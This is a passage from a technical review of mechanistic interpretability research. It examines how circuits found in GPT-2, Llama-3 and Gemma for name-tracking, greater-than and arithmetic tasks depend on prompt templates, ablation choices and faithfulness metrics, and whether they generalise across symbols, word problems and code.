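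If the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same examples, patching will mostly miss these heads. But they will still be active on every prompt, and ablating them may hurt the model's performance. To control for this, researchers can vary the number and content of the examples and repeat the search with no examples.

The length of a prompt can change the behaviour itself. When Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 random sequences of four-digit numbers, it mostly continued short sequences with a number larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers rose as the sequences got longer, reaching half at 20 numbers.

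Many studies keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which can change the mix of templates. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts in each of two templates, and the model gets 90% of the first and 30% of the second right. The filter leaves 90 prompts from the first and 30 from the second, so the first template makes up 75% of the remaining data. The circuit will mostly reflect the template that the model answers more accurately.

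Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly can remove a substantial part of the data. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of IOI prompts correctly, so this filter would discard about a fifth of them. One control is to report accuracy for each template and keep equal numbers of prompts from each. Another is to check whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* does. This check requires enough errors, so the paper left out an addition benchmark because the full model had made only seven mistakes on the public test set.

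### Averages taken within one template

Ablation can have the same problem with unit C as patching, even though it doesn't require a corrupted prompt. The replacement value is often an average over prompts. If every prompt in the average ends in an equals sign, unit C's average is 5, and ablation replaces 5 with 5. The unit then looks unnecessary, and a circuit that leaves it out looks complete.

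The control is to average over several templates or over ordinary text. If half the prompts end in an equals sign, the average is 2.5, and ablating unit C lowers the log-probability of 66 by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. The drawback of the wider average is that unit C never outputs 2.5. An effect that appears under both kinds of average is more convincing than one that appears under only one.

### The greater-than circuit outside its template

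Hanna and colleagues carried out one of the first tests of a mathematical circuit on new wordings. They built their prompts from one sentence frame, 120 nouns and start years from the 12th to the 18th century. They measured performance as the total probability of all two-digit endings above the start year's last two digits, minus the total probability of the rest. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

They searched for the circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect only along chosen routes through the model. The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks of layers 9 to 11 raise the probability of later years. The score was 72.7% when the circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the model received the 01 version, and −36.6% when the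 two inputs were swapped.

They then changed the sentence. In the prompts below, YY stands for the last two digits of the last complete number:

| Prompt | What GPT-2 predicts | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Numbers above YY, correctly | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
| A gem's price "ranges from" 17YY dollars "to" 17 | Numbers above YY, correctly | Recovers 88.9% |
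| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Numbers above YY, correctly | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP block and two more heads |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY again, wrongly | Other components do the work |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Numbers on both sides of YY | Other components do the work |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Numbers above YY, wrongly | Recovers over 90% of the wrong behaviour |
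| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Numbers above YY, wrongly | Recovers over 90% of the wrong behaviour |

The first three rows show that GPT-2 uses the circuit for other sentences and for numbers that aren't years. The last two show that it uses the circuit even when there is no reason to expect a larger number. A war that began in 750 BC has to end in a year with a smaller number, but the sentence looks like the original template and GPT-2 uses the same circuit. It also uses the circuit on random sequences of numbers, where no relation holds.

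GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit on the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", even though the prompt states the relation explicitly. But GPT-2 also fails at the task with this prompt, so the result is weaker evidence that the circuit is narrow. It shows only that this wording doesn't trigger the circuit, not that GPT-2 has a second mechanism for finding larger numbers.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. The MLP blocks could work like a lookup table that holds the larger numbers for each start year, with cues in the text determining when the model uses it. They describe these tests as mainly qualitative, and every prompt in them ends partway through a number written in digits, so the results don't cover number words, word problems or code.

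### Ordinary inputs on which circuits fail

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a published circuit differs most from the full model. They tested the circuits for IOI, greater-than and a task in which a small model predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation.

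They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If M(y) is the full model's probability for token y and C(y) is the circuit's, then

KL = sum over y of M(y) × log(M(y) / C(y))

It equals 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as the circuit gives less probability to the tokens the model favours. For each task, they ran the circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Every part of the model outside the circuit received its input from the corrupted prompt.

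The researchers paired clean and corrupted prompts in two ways. In matched pairs, the corrupted prompt kept the same details from the clean prompt as it did when other researchers found the circuit, such as the place and object in IOI or the event and century in greater-than. In mixed pairs, any corrupted prompt could go with any clean one.

| Circuit | Mean KL, matched pairs | Largest KL, matched pairs | Mean KL, mixed pairs | Largest KL, mixed pairs |
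|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Changing only the corrupted prompts made the IOI circuit look about nine times worse on average, and the greater-than circuit about 26 times worse. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairs by arguing that the explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't depend on places or objects, so changing them shouldn't matter. The much worse results suggest that changing them does matter, and that the matched prompts had been supplying information the circuit lacks.

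The IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit predicted "them". The corrupted prompt names three different people, and "them" would complete it naturally, so it probably influenced the circuit's prediction through the components outside the circuit. The circuit also did badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but the dataset contains only eight objects, and sentences about basketballs were also among the worst.

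The circuit still failed on some matched pairs. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model predicted Stephen as the recipient, but the circuit predicted Jacob. The ten worst matched pairs all contain "had a lot of fun at", while the ten worst mixed pairs all contain "went to the".

The mathematical circuit was the most robust of the three. Even in the ten worst mixed pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the full model's. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso attribute those cases to late start years such as 1694, which leave few valid endings, while the corrupted year 01 leaves nearly all of them valid. That difference cannot explain the gap between matched and mixed pairs, because the matched pairs also use 01. The result is still encouraging for the greater-than circuit, but every prompt came from the original frame, so it does not cover the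 wordings on which Hanna and colleagues saw the circuit produce wrong answers.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the IOI circuit as 26 attention heads of seven main types. According to the paper, the heads find all the names in the sentence, rule out any name that appears twice and output the one that remains. This works for the standard prompt about John and Mary, where only John appears twice.

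Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the template so that this procedure should fail. One variant inserts a sentence such as "Mary was happy", so that both names appear twice. Another inserts two such sentences, so that Mary appears three times. They measured the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and defined faithfulness as the circuit's value divided by the model's:

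| Times the right name appears | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperformed the full model. A researcher who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would have concluded that it generalizes almost perfectly.

Nainani and colleagues traced the result to the ablation. Some heads in the circuit detect a repeated name, and others then reduce the attention paid to it. In the original template, only John's name is repeated, so the circuit includes a path into the detecting heads only from the second "John". To test the circuit, researchers ablate all other paths by replacing them with averages. The new variants also repeat Mary's name, but the ablation cuts off the second "Mary", leaving only John for the circuit to suppress. In the full model,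 one of the suppressing heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as strongly to John as to Mary.

They then restored paths from the extra occurrences of Mary's name and repeated the original search on the new prompts. The search found the same 26 heads. The circuit grew from 110 edges to 120 for the first variant and 130 for the second, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. Faithfulness was about 0.77 and 0.79, leaving roughly a fifth of the effect unexplained.

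Nainani and colleagues have good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the same heads for these three templates. That evidence comes from the second search, because the original circuit's high scores were a product of the test. A study can check for this error by comparing the circuit with the full model on each new template and treating a faithfulness well above 1 as a warning. These templates involve names, but the same error could occur in arithmetic if a study fixes the position of each number and averages over everything else.

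### Circuits that cluster by prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid the corrupted prompt altogether. Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. It starts from the fact that an attention head decides how strongly to attend from one token to another by computing a score from the residual streams at the two positions. If d and s are the two streams, the score can be written as

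score = sum over k of σₖ × (d · uₖ) × (vₖ · s)

Here the directions uₖ and vₖ and the weights σₖ come from the head's parameters. Each k acts as a separate channel through which earlier components can influence the head. The stream d is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the method can calculate what each component contributes through each channel. It removes the largest contributions one at a time until the head no longer attends to the token, and the removed contributions become edges of the circuit. It treats s the same way, then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads.

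The prompts were IOI sentences in 15 wordings, and each wording came in two orders, one with the recipient's name first ("Mary and John … John gave") and one with the giver's name first ("John and Mary … John gave"). Franco and colleagues computed the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between every pair of circuits and grouped similar circuits together.

The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clean groups, one for each order of the names, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups according to the wording.

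The two groups in GPT-2 share important components, including head 9 of layer 9, which copies the chosen name to the output. But this head receives markedly different signals in the two cases. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item of a pair, and the copying head attends to the marked name. When the recipient comes first, this cannot work, and the head relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A comparison that only listed heads would count this head as evidence of consistency.

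Franco and colleagues found a related pattern when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, even though the languages shared many components.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups, because another language model wrote them. In GPT-2, the descriptions of 63% of the signals in a large sample passed a statistical test of whether they fitted. The study also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. A more serious limitation for arithmetic is that ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP block to produce its output. Stolfo and colleagues located the calculation in late MLP blocks, so the current method would leave out much of it.

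### Whether a circuit tied to a template is an artifact

A circuit that works for only one template may not be spurious, because the model may process different templates in different ways. In that case, the circuit for each template is correct. Wu and colleagues take this view of the template groups they found for subject-verb agreement. They add that the number of possible templates is unlimited, so a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates to judge how much to trust that an intervention will have the expected effect.

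The two groups of GPT-2 circuits for IOI support the objection. They depend on the template and describe something the model does. The method that found them uses no corrupted prompts or averages, and the difference between the groups makes sense given the order of the names. The circuit that outperformed its own model also depends on the template, but its advantage came from the ablation, and the full model does not solve the task that way.

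A discovery method may find different circuits for two templates even when the model treats them the same way, because several sets of edges can work equally well. Makou and colleagues propose checks to help tell whether the model treats the templates differently. The first is to repeat the search several times within each template to see how much the circuits vary when the template stays the same. The second is to run each template's circuit on the other template. If it works equally well there, the difference in structure has not been shown to affect the computation.

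Another check is to apply the whole procedure to a case where the answer is known. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when it contained one cue and to recall a memorized token when it contained another. Ablation confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the procedure detected the difference in these models.

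Hanna and colleagues applied the original greater-than circuit to lists of numbers. It recovered only part of the performance until they added three components. This suggests one shared mechanism with additions for lists. However, they did not check how much the circuit varies when the search is repeated on new samples from the same template.

The objection therefore holds for some circuits, but it also limits what they can show. If a model adds in one way after "44 + 22 =" and in another after "What is 44 plus 22?", a circuit found with the first prompt can accurately describe how the model handles that prompt but not how it adds in general. Researchers also cannot know in advance which changes to a prompt will change the circuit. The circuits differed by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M, so a set of templates varied enough for one model may be too narrow for another.

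## Testing one arithmetic circuit in symbols, words and code

Most of the template experiments so far used sentences about names. Two studies of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, instead test arithmetic by writing the same calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. (De Varda and colleagues compare numerals with number words in three languages.) The first study found a circuit that works for symbols and simple sentences but fails almost completely on word problems and code. The second found neurons that all three formats share, and concluded that arithmetic is largely independent of format at the level of neurons. Both findings can be true because the studies constrain different parts of the model. The second study also offers an explanation of why a model fails in one format and succeeds in another, but its evidence for that is weaker.

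### A circuit that waits, transfers and computes

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs to solve a problem such as 42 + 20 + 15 without writing out steps. They built a three-stage circuit in which the tokens first wait, then the last token collects information from the others, and finally it computes the answer alone.

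Waiting means that a token receives no information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues enforce it with context-aware mean ablation. For the token 20 in "42 + 20 + 15 =", the procedure is:

1. Keep 20 in its place and put random numbers before it, as in "7 + 20" and "91 + 20". The text after 20 doesn't matter, because tokens in this model receive information only from earlier tokens.
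2. Run the waiting layers on each of these prompts and record the residual stream at 20.
3. Average the recorded vectors and substitute the average for the real vector at the end of the waiting stage.

The average still represents 20 as the second number in a sum, but it contains nothing about 42. At the equals sign, the average is taken over the values of all three numbers, so it still represents that the model has to add three numbers, but not which ones.

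The other two stages restrict attention. Setting an attention head's score for a position to minus infinity gives that position no weight, so no information flows from it through that head. Every token can still attend to itself and to the marker that opens the text. Many heads put most of their attention on this marker, and blocking it ruins the model's performance.

Mamidanna and colleagues found the circuit on sums of three numbers, in three steps. (They number the layers from 0 to 31.)

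1. They lengthened the waiting stage one layer at a time. Performance stayed high while layers 0 to 14 waited and collapsed when layer 15 waited too.
2. From layer 15 onward, they let only the last token look at other tokens. Performance did not drop.
3. They then shortened the period in which the last token could look back. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough.

They define faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy on the prompts that the full model answers correctly. It was 0.995 for sums of three numbers but lower for two other symbolic problems, at 0.854 for A + B and 0.710 for A × B. The same circuit in Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.503 for A × B.

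The transfer stage needs very few heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16, and the circuit still got 95.5% of the three-number sums right. Three of the five remaining heads attend from the last token to the first, second and third number respectively. The same heads mattered when the researchers repeated the removal in the full model, which suggests that the circuit isn't a shortcut created by the ablation.

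Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary by another method. Yan switched off all attention from a chosen layer to the end of the model, on prompts such as "Calculate: 412+359 =". Accuracy fell to about zero when the ablation included layer 16 and stayed above 99.9% when it began at layer 17. (Yan counts layers from 1, so the paper calls them 17 and 18. Its text also puts the threshold one layer earlier than its table of results does.)

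It is less clear how the operands are encoded once they reach the last token. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) converts the last token's internal state after each attention block into a prediction over the vocabulary. The first operand was the top prediction at some layer in 49% of cases, and usually only one of the two operands appeared this way. The other may be present in a form that this conversion doesn't detect.

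The circuit researchers find also depends on the type of ablation they use. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of preventing tokens from exchanging the numbers in the early layers, including one that let each token attend only to itself and the opening marker. All four gave a faithfulness of zero. Mamidanna and colleagues argue that these methods also destroy general processing, such as recognizing that the prompt is a sum. A researcher using only one of these methods could have concluded that tokens must exchange the numbers in the early layers.

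### The same circuit on word problems and code

Mamidanna and colleagues then applied the circuit to other ways of asking for A + B and A − B:

| Format | Addition prompt | Faithfulness, addition | Faithfulness, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "A+B=" | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| Statement | "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Question | "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
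| Instruction | "If you add A to B, you will get" | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Word problem | "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python | "a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print" | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The full model answered at least 99% of the prompts correctly in every format except bare symbols, where it got 96.2% of additions and 89.9% of subtractions right. The failures on word problems and code are therefore due to the circuit rather than the full model.

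The circuit's success on statements, questions and instructions is good evidence against one kind of template artifact. A circuit that depended on the layout "A+B=" should have failed on these prompts, because they contain no equals sign and the numbers appear at different distances from the end.

Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that word problems and code need additional components for understanding the text. The ablation method points to a more specific explanation. If they built the averages for the cookie problem as they did for the symbols, by varying only the numbers, then everything constant in the template survives the waiting stage, including the fact that the question asks for a total. The averages would erase only information about a number that has moved away from that number's own token.

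In the Python prompt, for example, the full model might copy the value of A to the later "a" inside the print command, and the last token would read it from there. The ablation would erase that copy. The circuit also prevents the last token from attending to earlier tokens after layer 16, so it would fail if the model collected the numbers later. Both explanations concern how or when the numbers reach the last token, and they leave open how it calculates with them.

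The study didn't search for a new circuit on word problems or code, so it doesn't show how different a successful circuit would have to be. It also used only one story and one program for each operation. A longer transfer stage might be enough to make the circuit work on both word problems and code.

### Neurons that three formats share

Naganna and colleagues looked for shared parts at the other end of the process. They studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each operator and format, they collected 200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They used 100 to rank neurons and the other 100 to test the resulting circuits.

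To decide where to look, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's activations. In Llama-3-8B, a probe could read the answer at the last token with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 onward, in all three formats. The researchers therefore ranked only neurons at the last token, starting from layer 16. The ranking had two stages:

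1. Attribution patching estimated every neuron's effect on the answer, and the top 2,000 neurons in each layer became candidates.
2. Activation patching measured the effect of each candidate directly, and the top 200 in each layer went on to the later analyses.

The first stage ranks neurons by their mean effect plus one standard deviation. Naganna and colleagues say that this favours neurons with high and consistent effects, but among neurons with the same mean, it gives higher scores to those whose effects vary more. A neuron with an effect of 0.4 on every prompt scores 0.4, while one with an effect of 0.8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest scores 0.8. This ranking may be suitable for finding neurons that each handle only some sums, as the "bag of heuristics" account predicts. However, being a candidate is not evidence that a neuron matters on every prompt.

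They next compared the top k neurons per layer in the three formats. The Jaccard index across all three sets peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell. Chance cannot explain the fall, because chance overlap rises as the sets grow. The three sets overlap most among the neurons with the largest effects. But they didn't run the same search on non-mathematical tasks, and a small set of neurons that helps the model output any number would produce a similar peak.

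Two ablation experiments tested the shared neurons. The keep-only test replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with averages. Faithfulness on addition and subtraction came close to the full model's with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, but it improved more gradually on multiplication and division. The paper doesn't explain how it tested 500 neurons per layer after keeping 200. The knockout test replaced only the shared neurons' activations with averages. Faithfulness fell quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

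Faithfulness here does not mean what it means in the study by Mamidanna and colleagues. Naganna and colleagues divide the raw score, or logit, of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. They then rescale the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a fully ablated model scores 0. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 18 and a wrong answer 20. The ratio is 0.9. If the ratio is 1 in the intact model and 0.5 in the fully ablated one, then

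faithfulness = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The circuit gets a high score although its answer is wrong. In the other study, the same prompt would count as a complete failure.

Naganna and colleagues also asked whether a shared neuron does the same thing in each format. They assigned each neuron to one or more heuristic families according to the patterns it responds to, such as operands in a certain range or results with a certain remainder. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 30.6% of the neurons received exactly the same families in all three formats:

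| Operator | Same families in all three formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Exact agreement is a strict test, because a neuron fails it if it lies just above the threshold for a family in one format and just below it in another. The average overlap between a neuron's families in two formats is a more lenient measure, and it gave a Jaccard index of 0.75. But this overlap is high even by chance when a few families are very common. For multiplication it was 0.76, and shuffling the families among the neurons still gave 0.57. The neurons' roles are clearly related across formats, but the paper's statement that shared neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families" is too strong.

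### Different routes to the same late layers

Mamidanna and colleagues constrain the whole path from the numbers to the answer. Naganna and colleagues leave all the attention heads and the layers before layer 16 intact, so in their experiments the numbers can reach the last token differently in each format. Word problems could therefore use a different route from symbols and then rely on many of the same late neurons.

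In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for such a sequence. (CoT stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.) They first separated translating a word problem into an expression from calculating the expression's value. Without written steps, calculation was the main obstacle. Across four Llama and Qwen models, writing out steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points on calculation, but only 17.6 points on translation with numbers and 6.7 points on translation with letters such as x and y.

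They then examined the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B on simple word problems. Information about the operation reached the last token around layers 13 and 14, the operands followed in layers 15 and 16, and the MLP blocks began to calculate at about layer 18.

To test this order, they copied the last token's state from a problem that amounts to 5 + 3 into one that amounts to 11 − 7, one layer at a time:

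| Layer of the copied state | Answer that the copy makes more likely | What the copied state carries |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18, or 11 + 7 | The operation only |
| 15 and 16 | 8, increasingly | The operation and the operands |
| 18 | 8 | Everything needed for the answer |

At layer 14, the model applies the copied operation to the numbers in its own prompt. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result with a problem written in letters. Copying a state from a problem whose answer is x − y made the model favour 2 over 8 on a 5 + 3 problem. This worked even when the two problems had unrelated wordings.

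This is strong evidence that the model represents the operation in a form that doesn't depend on the template. But Cheng and colleagues copied the entire state at one position and left the analysis of individual components to later work. Different heads could detect addition in a story and in a question about x and y, as long as both groups write a similar signal.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) extended the analysis to realistic multi-step problems, using the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. They probed the model's state just before the final answer. Names and objects from the story stopped being readable at layer 22. The operands became readable at layer 40, halfway through the model as in Llama-3-8B, and the answer emerged after that.

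By patching between pairs of problems that differ by one calculation step, Qu and Gomes found that the model selects which operations to perform between layers 22 and 36. When a problem contains a distracting clause, some attention heads in these layers attend to it and the model selects the wrong operations. Adjusting the strength of some of these heads corrected 51% of the failures. A model can therefore fail on a word problem before its late layers begin to calculate.

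### Number representations across contexts

For late neurons to work in every format, the numbers should reach them in a similar form. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used a specialized probe to test how similar these forms are. The probe has a fixed table that represents each integer as a list of sines and cosines with different periods. It projects an activation into the same form and picks the integer that matches best.

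The researchers tested the probe on numbers it had not seen in training. In word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes, it identified the number with over 90% accuracy in most combinations of model and layer. When a probe was trained on all but one of a model's layers, its accuracy on the layer left out was between 95% and 100% for the intermediate layers of three models, but much lower for the first and last. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the representations of a number are interchangeable across contexts and layers.

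Probes trained on natural text worked about as well on mathematical prompts, but those trained on mathematical prompts did less well on natural text. They had partly learned features of the bare arithmetic format. Štefánik and colleagues warn that conclusions from purely synthetic prompts may not generalize. The same concern applies to circuits found with one template.

Most of this evidence shows only that a probe can read the number, not that the model uses the same information when it calculates. The finding also concerns numbers that appear in the prompt, and the digits of a result can behave differently. Yan looked for directions in the last token's activations that represent a particular digit of the sum. A direction for the tens digit, learned from sums with one hundreds digit, usually failed to change the tens digit correctly when the hundreds digit was different, but it worked again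 after a suitable rotation. Directions learned from "Calculate: a+b =" transferred well to two paraphrases of that prompt and much less well to a third.

### Copying activations from one format to another

Naganna and colleagues go beyond showing that the formats share neurons. They also claim that when a model solves a problem in one format and fails in another, the cause is the activation state of a shared circuit and not a different circuit. Their evidence comes from cross-format transfer:

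1. Find a pair of numbers that the model handles correctly in one format, the donor, and incorrectly in another, the target.
2. Run the donor prompt and store the activations of the shared neurons at the last token.
3. Run the target prompt with those activations in place of its own, and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Count how often the target's answer becomes correct.

The main results are for transfers from code and word problems into symbolic arithmetic. Transferring about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the donor was a word problem. The results from code were more variable and got worse in larger circuits. Patching the same number of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

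The donor and target have the same operands and therefore the same correct answer. The transfer covers layers 16 to 31, and the answer is readable in the donor from layer 19, so the patched activations may carry the finished answer into the target. The experiment would then succeed regardless of how the model normally reaches the answer in the target format.

The structure of an MLP block makes this likely. The block's output is

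output = sum over neurons i of (activation of i) × (output vector of i)

Each neuron's output vector is a fixed parameter of the model, so a given activation adds the same vector to the residual stream in a story as in an equation. If the donor's late neurons add "66" to the stream, copying their activations into the target adds "66" there too. The random-neuron control shows that the shared neurons have a special influence on the answer, which the keep-only and knockout tests had already indicated, but it doesn't address this copying.

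A mismatched donor, with the same operator but different operands, would separate the two explanations. Suppose the model gets "44 + 22 =" wrong, and the donors are word problems that it gets right:

| What the shared neurons carry | Donor with 44 and 22 | Donor with 31 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The finished answer, or the donor's operands | 66 | 48 |
| A signal that makes the late layers add correctly | 66 | 66 |

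With matched donors, both explanations predict 66. With a mismatched donor, an answer of 48 would show that the activations had replaced the target's calculation with the donor's. An answer of 66 would support the claim that a general state of the circuit had been missing. A mixture of digits from the two answers, such as 46 or 68, would suggest that the neurons carry only part of the answer.

Naganna and colleagues list this control in their methods section, where the three conditions are matched donors, mismatched donors and random neurons. But their text and figure captions give results only for matched donors and random neurons. Without a recovery rate for mismatched donors, their argument lacks the most important comparison for their conclusion.

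Related experiments suggest how it would turn out. Yan overwrote the last token's entire residual stream in Llama-3-8B with the state from a donor prompt, a sum with different numbers. The model always gave the donor's answer when the state was overwritten at the end of layer 16 or later, and never when it was overwritten earlier. Cheng and colleagues saw the donor's answer take over between layers 15 and 18. Both studies copied the whole state, while Naganna and colleagues copied a small set of neurons, so the outcome could differ. But most of the family labels Naganna and colleagues gave the shared addition neurons describe the result rather than the operands (about 81% of labels in code and 75% in word problems), so these neurons would probably carry the donor's result.

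The transfer also cannot show where a failure began. The activations of late neurons depend on everything that happens earlier in the model. If the heads that serve one format deliver the wrong number, the shared neurons will be in the wrong state, and correcting them would still fix the answer. An error can also arise after the calculation. In Llama-3.2-3B, Štefánik and colleagues could read the correct result from inside the model in 94.4% of the division problems that it got wrong and 56.8% of such subtraction problems. Certain layers appeared to overwrite the correct result. Removing any one of the three worst layers for division reduced errors by between 27% and 64%.

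The overlap and the two ablation tests support Naganna and colleagues' claim that the three formats share important late neurons, independently of the transfer experiment. But only the transfer experiment examined failed prompts, so the other tests don't support their explanation of why formats fail.

A better transfer experiment would move the operation from one format to another without moving the answer. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using simple operations on the integers from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p. Shan took the model's state when it was asked for the number before 3, subtracted its state when it was asked for the number after 3, and added the difference to a run in which it was asked for the letter after i.

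If the difference carries the operation, the model's answer should shift from j toward h, the letter before i. If the difference carries the source's answer, 2, there is no reason to expect a shift toward h. Shan compared the effect with the effects of a difference between the wrong operations and of 32 random vectors of the same length. Shan intervened in layers 20 and 21, just before the layer where copying a state starts to transfer the donor's answer.

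Only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, domains and operations passed in both rounds of testing. That combination transferred the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters, with one particular wording of the prompt. Shan couldn't test most of the others because the model didn't perform the basic tasks reliably enough, so they aren't real failures of transfer. Twelve combinations qualified in the first round and six in the second. The result shows that an operation can move between two notations separately from the answer, but the task was much simpler than adding the numbers in a story.

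## Whether shared circuits predict correct answers on new inputs

If a model relies on a recurring circuit to calculate, it should be more accurate on problems that engage the circuit than on problems that don't. Researchers can test this without knowing what the circuit computes. They find a circuit on one set of problems, measure how strongly it is engaged on others, and compare that with the model's accuracy. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption behind such tests as common: a model succeeds on a new kind of input if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task.

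Two studies test this idea on arithmetic. Alan Sun's *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compares additions with different numbers of digits, and de Varda and colleagues compare numerals with number words. Both find that accuracy and circuits change together. The evidence is better for number words because it extends to individual problems within a single model, but differences in difficulty between problems could still explain it.

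### Addition problems of different lengths

Sun works with soft circuits, in which every edge has a graded score. The score of edge e is

c(e) = average over problems of (L without e − L with e)

where L measures the model's performance. In the addition experiment, L is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, so c(e) is large when removing the edge changes those predictions a lot. Sun estimates all the scores with EAP-IG.

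Sun divides a task into subtasks, finds a soft circuit for each, and measures the similarity of two circuits by the Spearman correlation of their scores. A model is ε-circuit stable if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, the average similarity between the circuits of two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if the correlation between their circuits is at least α.

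The model is Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 2 billion parameters and, in this analysis, more than 79,000 edges. Its task is to complete "a + b =" after three solved examples. Each number has between one and eight digits, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 subtasks. Sun groups α-equivalent subtasks into families, and the number of families depends on α:

| Cut-off α | Families of addition problems |
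|---|---|
| 0.4 | One |
| 0.53 | Problems with a longer first number have separated from those with a longer second number |
| 0.6 | About five: equal lengths, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a one-digit second number |
| Close to 1 | 64, one for each subtask |

The same 64 circuits therefore support both the claim that Gemma has one addition circuit and the claim that it has several. Sun takes the single family at a cut-off of 0.4 as a sign that all additions rely on some common components, and the five families at 0.6 as a sign that the model treats additions differently depending on their length. To show that the five families don't depend on the cut-off, Sun also plots the circuits with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane, and the families form separate groups there too. The plot is evidence that the groups exist,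 but it doesn't show how much they differ.

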